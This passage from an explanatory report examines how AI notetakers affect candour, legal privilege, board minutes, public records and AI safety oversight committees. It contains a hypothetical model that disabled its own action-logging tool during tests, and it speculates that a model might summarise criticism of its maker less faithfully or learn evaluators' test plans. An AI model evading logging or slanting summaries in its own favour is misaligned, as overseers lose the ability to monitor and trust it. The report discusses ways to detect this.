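Legal risk gives people a further reason for caution. US federal law generally allows a recording if one participant consents, while California requires everyone's consent. Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* explains that one person's consent isn't enough under federal law if the recording is made to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). The people suing Otter.ai argue that using their conversations to train its software was such a purpose.

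In August 2026, the federal judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter proceed. They rest on federal and Californian wiretapping law and an Illinois law on biometric data such as voiceprints, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims, but let the plaintiffs revise them. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) adds that several plaintiffs hadn't adequately shown that they could reasonably expect privacy.

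Otter argued that its notetaker is a tool of whoever switches it on, like a tape recorder. The judge found it plausible that Otter kept and used the conversations for its own commercial purposes, which would make the company a third party. Two notetakers that look identical on screen could therefore be treated differently in law, depending on whether their makers train models on the conversations.

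Other cases show that courts haven't settled the matter. The table shows where five of them stood as of late October 2026, based on *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) and, for the last case, Holland & Knight (2026).

| Case | Product | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Otter.ai | Notetaker that joins the call | Main claims can go ahead |
| Chamberlain v. Granola | Notetaker that runs unseen on a user's computer | Plaintiff has sued |
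| Thompson v. SoundHound AI | Voice agent that answered a restaurant's phone | Plaintiff has sued |
| Thele v. Google | Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Court dismissed the complaint because plaintiffs showed no concrete harm; they have amended it |
| Lisota v. Heartland Dental | Call platform | Court dismissed the federal wiretapping claim |

The SoundHound case depends on the difference between recording a call and having an AI listen to it. The caller heard that the call would be recorded, but she argues that this didn't tell her an outside AI company would receive and use her words.

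According to the complaint, Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark to tell others that it is running, but customers have to turn them on. If the courts require clear notice, people will be better protected, but the chilling effect could grow because more of them will know about the listener.

Recording laws probably influence some employees much more than others. In Kolmogorov Law's survey, only 35 percent knew that some states require everyone's consent to record, and 41.8 percent did not know that recording laws applied to work meetings. Lawyers and executives know more about the risks, so they may be the first to hold back.

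### Transcripts as evidence

PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) describes a New York Times report that corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers from meetings. Human minutes are selective, but a transcript preserves jokes, offhand remarks and statements the speaker corrected a moment later. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, lawyers for employees now routinely ask for recordings, transcripts and summaries in employment disputes.

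As on the Marathon call, notetakers elsewhere have kept recording after people left. Fortune (2026) describes software that records the remaining participants' gossip and then emails the transcript to the whole team. Joe Lazzarotti, a lawyer who advises companies on such mishaps, calls the results "some of the most excruciating problems".

Attorney-client privilege normally prevents a court from forcing a client to reveal confidential discussions with a lawyer about legal advice. Lawyers worry that a notetaker could destroy that protection, and they often cite a ruling about a chatbot. In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) decided that prosecutors could read approximately 31 documents recording exchanges between Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges. Heppner had used Claude to work out possible defences without instructions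 from his lawyers.

Rakoff gave three reasons, and they don't all carry over to a notetaker:

- Claude isn't a lawyer. When a company's staff talk to their lawyer in a meeting, they are talking to a lawyer, whether or not software is listening.
- The exchanges weren't confidential. The privacy policy allowed Anthropic to collect what users typed, train on it and disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. A notetaker with similar terms could face the same objection, while a business contract that rules out such uses might avoid it.
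- Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude, which told users that it couldn't give any. Rakoff thought this was a closer question, and that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent if the lawyer had told Heppner to use it. A notetaker that a lawyer switches on to record her own client meeting is nearer to that situation.

Rakoff also rejected protection for lawyers' preparatory work, because Heppner had acted on his own. The most worrying part for meetings is a footnote in which Rakoff wrote that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he would have given up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

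The Associated Press article on ABC News gives only one reason for the ruling, that Heppner had shared the documents with a third party, but Rakoff expressly relied on more than the use of an outside platform. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) disputes commentary claiming that any use of AI in legal matters automatically gives up privilege. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists another case, Warner v. Gilbarco, in which the court protected work prepared with AI.

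Fear of losing legal privilege can silence people even when that fear is exaggerated. The lawyer Justin Daniels waits until the notetaker is off, whether or not a court has ruled that using one can forfeit privilege.

Clifford Chance recommends that companies turn off automatic sharing, restrict recording of sensitive discussions, and consider having a lawyer write the notes when legal advice comes up. Turning off automatic sharing would have kept the Marathon transcript out of Waninger's inbox, but her lawyers could still have obtained it.

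## Boards, public bodies and committees that oversee AI

Company board minutes have long recorded decisions and the reasons for them, but seldom who said what. AI notetakers usually attribute every remark to a named speaker, so boards, councils and government agencies have begun to write rules for them.

### Minutes and transcripts in the boardroom

*Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025), joint guidance from the Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Governance Institute of Australia, advises against attributing arguments to individual directors, partly because directors sometimes argue for a view they don't hold in order to test a proposal. A transcript would keep such a remark under the director's name, and a court could read it years later. The two bodies think this level of detail may stifle debate.

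The two bodies do want minutes to record abstentions and votes against a resolution. But if a director asks hard questions about a merger and then votes for it, the minutes don't link those questions to her. She can ask the minute-taker to note her comment, though they advise caution about that too. The custom protects frank questions, but it also hides who had doubts.

They also expect AI to miss some of the directors' disagreements with management. A program that drafts minutes from a transcript and the board papers may rely too heavily on the papers, which management wrote, and leave out the directors' challenges to them. It may also favour a dominant speaker or whoever sits nearest the microphone. These are professional judgements rather than measurements, though language models that summarised European Parliament debates did leave out some speakers more than others. A company could test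 its own software on a transcript in which a director opposes management's recommendation, with and without the board paper, and count how often the objection appears in the drafts.

British advice is similar, but more detailed about what happens to the transcript. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026) combines the law firm's views with new guidance from the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, the professional body for company secretaries. The procedure goes roughly like this:

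1. The board adopts a policy that treats AI transcripts and summaries as temporary aids, and lists the topics for which someone must switch the AI off or get special approval.
2. Participants learn in advance what the software will capture, who can see it and how long the company will keep it. A generic notification from the meeting platform isn't enough.
3. The company secretary checks the AI's output for omissions, misattributions and lost context, and edits it into minutes.
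4. The board approves the minutes at its next meeting.
5. The company deletes the AI material, unless a lawsuit, an investigation or a request for information obliges it to keep it.

British companies must keep board minutes for at least ten years, but if a board meets every two months, the transcript would last only about two months. Under the deterrence model, early deletion should make directors less guarded. It can't remove their worry, because a dispute that starts within those two months stops the deletion, and directors don't know in advance which meetings will lead to one.

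A director who asks to switch the software off partway through a meeting tells everyone that she is about to say something awkward, a problem the lawyers don't discuss. The board can avoid this by agreeing beforehand on a list of topics for which the software will be off, so that nobody has to ask.

Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), produced with the Society for Corporate Governance, surveyed company secretaries and in-house lawyers at 92 public and 14 private companies. Among the public companies that answered each question, 51 percent had no AI policy or guidance specific to the board, and 71 percent didn't know whether directors had used AI for meeting-related work in the previous six months. Only 8 percent expected a person to check the AI's output. The survey had no questions about notetakers or candour, so it covers boards' rules but not how directors talk.

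### What counts as a public record

Government bodies can't delete material just because it might embarrass them. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains which AI output US agencies must manage as records. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the memo to 21 August.

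Whether an AI meeting summary is a federal record depends mainly on how officials use it. It is likely to be one if they circulate it or treat it as the official account, but notes that one person keeps as a memory aid are probably not records. An agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one it used to create a later record, once the later record exists. This suggests that an agency could delete a transcript after writing the minutes from it, though the memo doesn't explicitly apply the rule to transcripts.

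Under these rules an official can often avoid creating a record by not sharing her notes. Suppose an AI summary of a safety inspection meeting includes a colleague's doubt about a bridge. The summary is probably a record that a later inquiry can find if she emails it to the team, but probably not if she keeps it to herself. Keeping it to herself also means the team isn't reminded of the doubt. Agencies must still document important committee meetings, so the doubt should still be recorded if whoever writes the official account thinks it worth including.

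According to the New Zealand Government's *Public information and AI*, AI doesn't change what counts as a public record. The Florida League of Cities' *Records Retention and Logging Guidelines for AI Use* (2026) advises keeping AI working drafts until the final version is out. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *AI Governance Card* warns state agencies that the public may be able to obtain transcripts under the state's information law, and tells them not to record confidential meetings.

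Some towns label minutes written with AI. The Florida League of Cities' *City Spotlights Meetings and Minutes* (2025) describes minutes from Clearfield, Utah, with a note that Otter.ai transcribed the meeting, ChatGPT summarised it and the City Recorder has final approval. West Fairlee, Vermont, publishes its AI transcripts. Residents can see from Clearfield's label that software helped choose what went into the minutes, but they would need a transcript or recording to find out what it left out.

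A public body can't fully control the software visitors use in its meetings. *Guidance on AI notetaker apps* (2024), from Derbyshire County Council in England, responded to reports that outside attendees were forwarding meeting invitations to AI apps without permission, sometimes so that the app could attend in their place. The council forbids AI notetakers in any meeting unless someone has first assessed the risks to personal data.

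The strongest public-sector argument for recording comes from closed meetings that went badly. Perth Voice's *Sensitive info push sparks hacker fears* (2022) reports a proposal by the state government of Western Australia to make councils record confidential meetings and give the tapes to the state archives. An inquiry into Perth's city council had struggled to work out what went wrong in closed meetings. One set of secret meetings concerned the heritage listing of a building that the then lord mayor owned. Council staff feared that journalists and others might get hold of the tapes. Those fears are reasonable, but the public also had good reason to want a record of the meetings that the council kept most private.

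### Keeping names out of it

The Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute, is the best-known rule for frank discussion. It lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. On that wording, a participant who makes a transcript with speakers' names doesn't break the rule as long as nobody outside the meeting sees it. If the software automatically sends the transcript to invitees who didn't attend, that probably does break the rule.

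Other organisations ban the software itself. The *Recording Transcription Policy* of the IRI, a US trade association for the retirement-income industry, forbids members to record or transcribe IRI meetings by any means, so that they can share views that may still change. IRI staff may record meetings to write minutes, but only after warning members, who can then decline to take part. Members who stay are still recorded, but only the IRI has a copy.

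Harvard University's *AI Assistant Guidelines* list reduced participation as a risk of AI meeting assistants and compare it to the effect of audio or video recording. The comparison suggests that Harvard is mostly concerned about meetings being recorded, with or without AI.

### AI systems on the board

A few companies have given an AI a formal role in their decisions. The table shows four, based on accounts from Fergana News, an outlet covering Central Asia, and from the organisations themselves.

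| System | Organisation | Year | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | Deep Knowledge Ventures, Hong Kong | 2014 | Vote on investment decisions |
| Alicia T. | Tieto, Finnish IT company | 2016 | Part of one division's leadership |
| Aiden Insight | International Holding Company, Abu Dhabi | 2024 | Board observer without a vote |
| SKAI | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund | 2025 | Board member with a vote |

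Aiden Insight is an AI that analyses discussions as they happen. Axios' *AI shakes up corporate boards* (2024) reports that the technology company G42 built it on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, the company that uses Aiden formally records Aiden's contributions in its minutes. If a board did this while following the Australian custom of not recording which director said what, a later reader would find the AI's advice under its own name but not learn which director argued against it.

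The INSEAD authors think that AI often avoids contentious debates and can't argue for its recommendations. They also describe a tool that recommended giving one director less speaking time and others more, and avoiding loaded phrases such as "no-brainer". A director who follows such advice is changing how she speaks to suit the AI, which may be useful if she was talking too much.

SKAI has the most formal power of the current systems. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presented it as an independent board member with voting rights, and the fund told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that it had elected an independent director. Yet Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, and SKAI isn't among the four independent directors. This matters because only independent directors sit on the fund's audit committee.

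SKAI's right to sit on the board is also in question. Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) points out that under Kazakhstan's company law only a natural person can be a director. Directors can't delegate their duties either, but somebody has to upload SKAI's documents and, if the board votes by post, sign its ballot. The fund replied to minority shareholders that a special law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Unicase argues that this law covers who elects directors, not who can be one. It advises investors to seek compensation terms in case a court later cancels a board decision.

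Little is known about SKAI's effect on discussion. The Kazakh prime minister's press release *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes the first meeting it attended. Directors asked how efficiently projects were running, and the head of management replied that results were in line with plans. SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75 percent and would comfortably exceed the year's target. The release mentions no vote or disagreement, but a government press release might leave these out.

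Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* states, in its appendix on digital technology, that SKAI has taken part in six board meetings. The board considered 79 matters at 21 meetings in 2025, so six meetings would cover about 23 matters at that rate. Few boards vote against management often enough for a change to show up in 23 matters. The fund has loaded board documents going back to 2008 into SKAI, so it could eventually compare how often directors objected before and after SKAI joined.

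SKAI's vote could change the outcome only when the other directors are closely split, but its analysis can reach every director on every item. Experiments on AI advice suggest that its analysis probably influences decisions more than its vote does. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Gets a Board Seat* (2025) describes trials of ChatGPT with a real executive team. ChatGPT's suggestions included woollen blankets, which the executives had already discussed. The researchers concluded that AI could enrich such discussions only if management was actively engaged.

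### Committees and evaluators who oversee AI

AI companies are setting up more meetings to find out whether a system is dangerous. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Outsiders have also joined the work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access much like an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

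Both companies can redact some material from what these evaluators publish, although Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. A right to publish doesn't settle who may record a conversation between an evaluator and an engineer, or which software takes the notes. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The new teams will face the same question about recording. The companies are carrying out the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments on AI. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could include rules on recording.

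Oversight meetings depend on objections more than most meetings do. If an AI notetaker makes a sales team a little more guarded, the team may lose a few ideas. A safety committee might review many releases without a problem, so nearly all its value could lie in one remark about one release.

The committee also has to decide what silence means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of releases have a serious flaw, that one engineer knows about it whenever there is one, and that she never raises a false alarm. If she speaks up about a flaw with probability s, then after a meeting in which she says nothing:

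chance of a flaw = 0.05 × (1 − s) / [0.05 × (1 − s) + 0.95]

If a member would speak up about a flaw 90 percent of the time, her silence cuts the estimated chance of a flaw from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. If she would speak up only half the time, the chance is still 2.6 percent. The minutes would look the same in both cases, so an outsider who reads that nobody objected can't tell how reassuring that is without knowing how safe it was to object.

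Another problem is that the company under review may have made the notetaker. Maryland lets its agencies use Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot to transcribe meetings. If officials used Gemini to take notes while deciding whether it was safe enough to keep, the product would be summarising its own review. This could easily happen every week at an AI company.

If a committee overseeing an AI company uses that company's software to take notes, the company may be able to read the transcript, which would expose an engineer who had spoken frankly to an outside evaluator. If the company trains on its transcripts, a model could also learn how evaluators plan to test it. The model might summarise criticism of its maker less faithfully than other criticism. A committee could test for this by taking transcripts of people criticising an AI product, changing only the company's name, and having several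 companies' models summarise every version. If each model dropped more criticisms of its own maker than of other companies, the committee should use another company's software. Even if the software passes, people may hold back, since the experiments on AI judges show that people respond to what they believe about the machine.

Buying a rival's notetaker would remove that bias, but it would send the company's secrets to a competitor. A publicly available model, downloaded and run on an offline computer, avoids both problems. So does a person taking notes by hand who doesn't report to the manager whose project is under review.

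Outside evaluators may have heard the discussion, but the public will usually see only a few paragraphs that a company or an evaluator chose. *Establishing Oversight of AI-Generated Board Minutes* (Philip-Katyal, 2026) is a small example. Only members of the US directors' association that published the article can read all of it. Other readers get a short opening and three key points, one of which is that automated transcription may discourage directors from challenging management. According to a note underneath, AI wrote the key points and editors checked them.

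### One doubtful engineer and three kinds of record

In a hypothetical case, seven people at an AI company are meeting on Thursday to decide whether to release a model on Monday. An engineer attends for this item but has no vote. In 3 of her 200 test runs, the model switched off a tool that logs its actions. She suspects a bug in her test but isn't sure. Her manager wants to go ahead with the release. What follows is inferred from the theory and the experiments, none of which covered a release decision.

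With a verbatim AI transcript, the engineer knows that anyone with access can search for her words. If the bug was hers, she will have delayed a launch for nothing. If the model really is faulty and the company releases it anyway, she will have supplied evidence against her employer. She may therefore report "a few anomalies in the logging tests", or go to her manager privately on Wednesday, when he can talk her out of raising the problem without leaving a record. A bolder engineer might speak plainly because the transcript will prove that she did. The manager will also be on the record, and may order a second test because dismissing the first would look bad. An investigator could later read exactly what everyone said on Thursday, but not what they held back because of the transcript.

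When a person takes the minutes, the engineer can more easily say, "This may be my mistake, but it switched off the log three times." The minutes might then record that the committee asked about a test result and that management agreed to look into it. A year later, an investigator would learn that somebody had a concern, but not the figure of 3 in 200, who raised it, or who thought it could wait. Boards that follow the Australian advice would name a member who voted against the release, but the engineer has no vote. If the minute-taker thought the result was trivial, the minutes wouldn't mention it.

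In the third arrangement, everyone writes down privately, before any discussion, how likely a serious problem is and why. The chair then reads out the reasons without names, so the committee hears the figure of 3 in 200 before the manager speaks. Anonymity is limited, because everyone knows who ran the tests. Writing the views down also takes time, and a court could demand them. People who have written "low risk" may be slow to change their minds, as the observed voters in Zurich were. An investigator would learn what each person believed before the discussion, but not how the committee dealt with those views.

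The case for the full transcript is stronger than it may appear from this comparison. The people a bad release would harm aren't in the room and can't ask what the committee knew. A transcript would also protect the engineer if the company later blamed her for not speaking up. According to the AICD and Governance Institute of Australia, courts trust minutes more than directors' memories, and may doubt that a board considered a subject missing from its minutes. Prat's argument for keeping a record until the outcome is known applies here too.

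But a transcript can't capture a conversation that people have moved to the corridor, and at the Federal Reserve the transcripts seem to have improved preparation at the expense of discussion. That suggests recording the evidence and leaving the argument unrecorded, much as the Bank of England publishes transcripts of only the second day of its rate-setting meetings. A committee could do it like this:

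1. Before the meeting, each person sends a private view to someone outside management, such as an embedded evaluator.
2. The engineer and others present their test results, with a verbatim transcript.
3. Everyone stops recording. The chair reads out the private concerns, the group discusses them, and a person takes brief notes.
4. People may revise their private views, so that nobody has to defend an early guess.
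5. The committee records its decision, its reasons and any objections that remain. Whoever raised an objection checks the sentence describing it before the minutes go out.
6. The evaluator keeps the private views sealed until an agreed date, or until something goes wrong.

These steps draw on separate studies, so a company would have to try them together to learn whether they work. They add perhaps an hour to each decision. The seal is their weakest point, because an engineer has to trust that neither a court nor her employer will open it early. Step 5 takes little effort, and any committee could adopt it alone, whatever kind of record it keeps. A devil's advocate could also argue during step 3, though one who doesn't know about the logging test can't raise it.

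### When one summary feeds the next

Suppose the minutes of that meeting omit the engineer's doubt. A monthly safety report draws on the minutes, a board paper draws on the report, and a director reads an AI summary of the board paper. Some software for distributing board papers already offers such summaries, and the AICD and Governance Institute of Australia warn that they may leave out key issues. Nobody relying on these documents can restore the doubt unless they attended the meeting or check the transcript.

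Even a doubt that reaches the minutes may not last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each summary keeps a main point 95 percent of the time and a minor doubt 60 percent of the time, independently at each step. After four summaries the chances are:

main point: 0.95⁴ = 81%

minor doubt: 0.60⁴ = 13%

After the first summary, the main point is about one and a half times as likely to survive as the doubt, and after the last it is about six times as likely. Real summaries aren't independent, so a point that reaches a heading in the first may survive all the others, and the overall loss could be smaller. But if the same software writes each one, it may drop the same kind of remark every time.

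Errors can spread the same way. In *AI Notetakers* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown expects inaccuracies in a meeting record to spread into performance reviews, negotiations and investigations, though this is an opinion, not a measurement. The Kazakh press release may contain an error that could spread like this. It gives 7,227 contracts with 497 domestic producers for the first nine months of 2025, and 414 contracts with 516 producers for the same period of 2024. The 2024 figure looks wrong because some contracts would have to cover more than one producer. A journalist or a program summarising the page could report that contracts had risen more than seventeenfold. Readers of that summary would have no reason to suspect a mistake, let alone know whether SKAI, a press officer or a translator had made it.

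Checking an AI summary of a meeting requires the original record. Open Council Network, a website with AI summaries of local council meetings, warns that they can omit details or merge topics, and tells readers to compare important claims with the transcript or the minutes. If the council also drafted its minutes with AI, as Clearfield does, a reader who has only the minutes is comparing one AI-assisted summary with another. A person or a company's AI assistant searching the files can also mistake several documents based on the same summary for independent confirmation.

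Boards that delete transcripts to protect candour make any omission from the minutes permanent. Deleting them is still reasonable for most board business, because a careful company secretary and the directors can correct the minutes while they remember the meeting. It is riskier for a safety committee, where a doubt may come from a junior engineer who never sees the minutes.

An organisation that doesn't keep a record of people's doubts can't learn which ones to take seriously. Suppose a company has released 40 models. Someone expressed a doubt before 8 of the releases, and 2 of those 8 (25 percent) went badly. Of the other 32, one (about 3 percent) went badly, so a doubt was a useful warning. If the summaries left out every doubt, the company would know only that 3 of its 40 releases (7.5 percent) had gone badly. The next time an engineer expressed a doubt, the committee might put the risk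 at 7.5 percent instead of 25 percent.

The public would be even worse off, because it would see 40 decisions that looked unanimous and couldn't tell whether nobody had foreseen the three failures or somebody had and this was missing from the record. A company could prevent much of this by keeping a dated, anonymous list of doubts, separate from the summaries and never shortened. An outside evaluator could then compare the list with what happened after each release.
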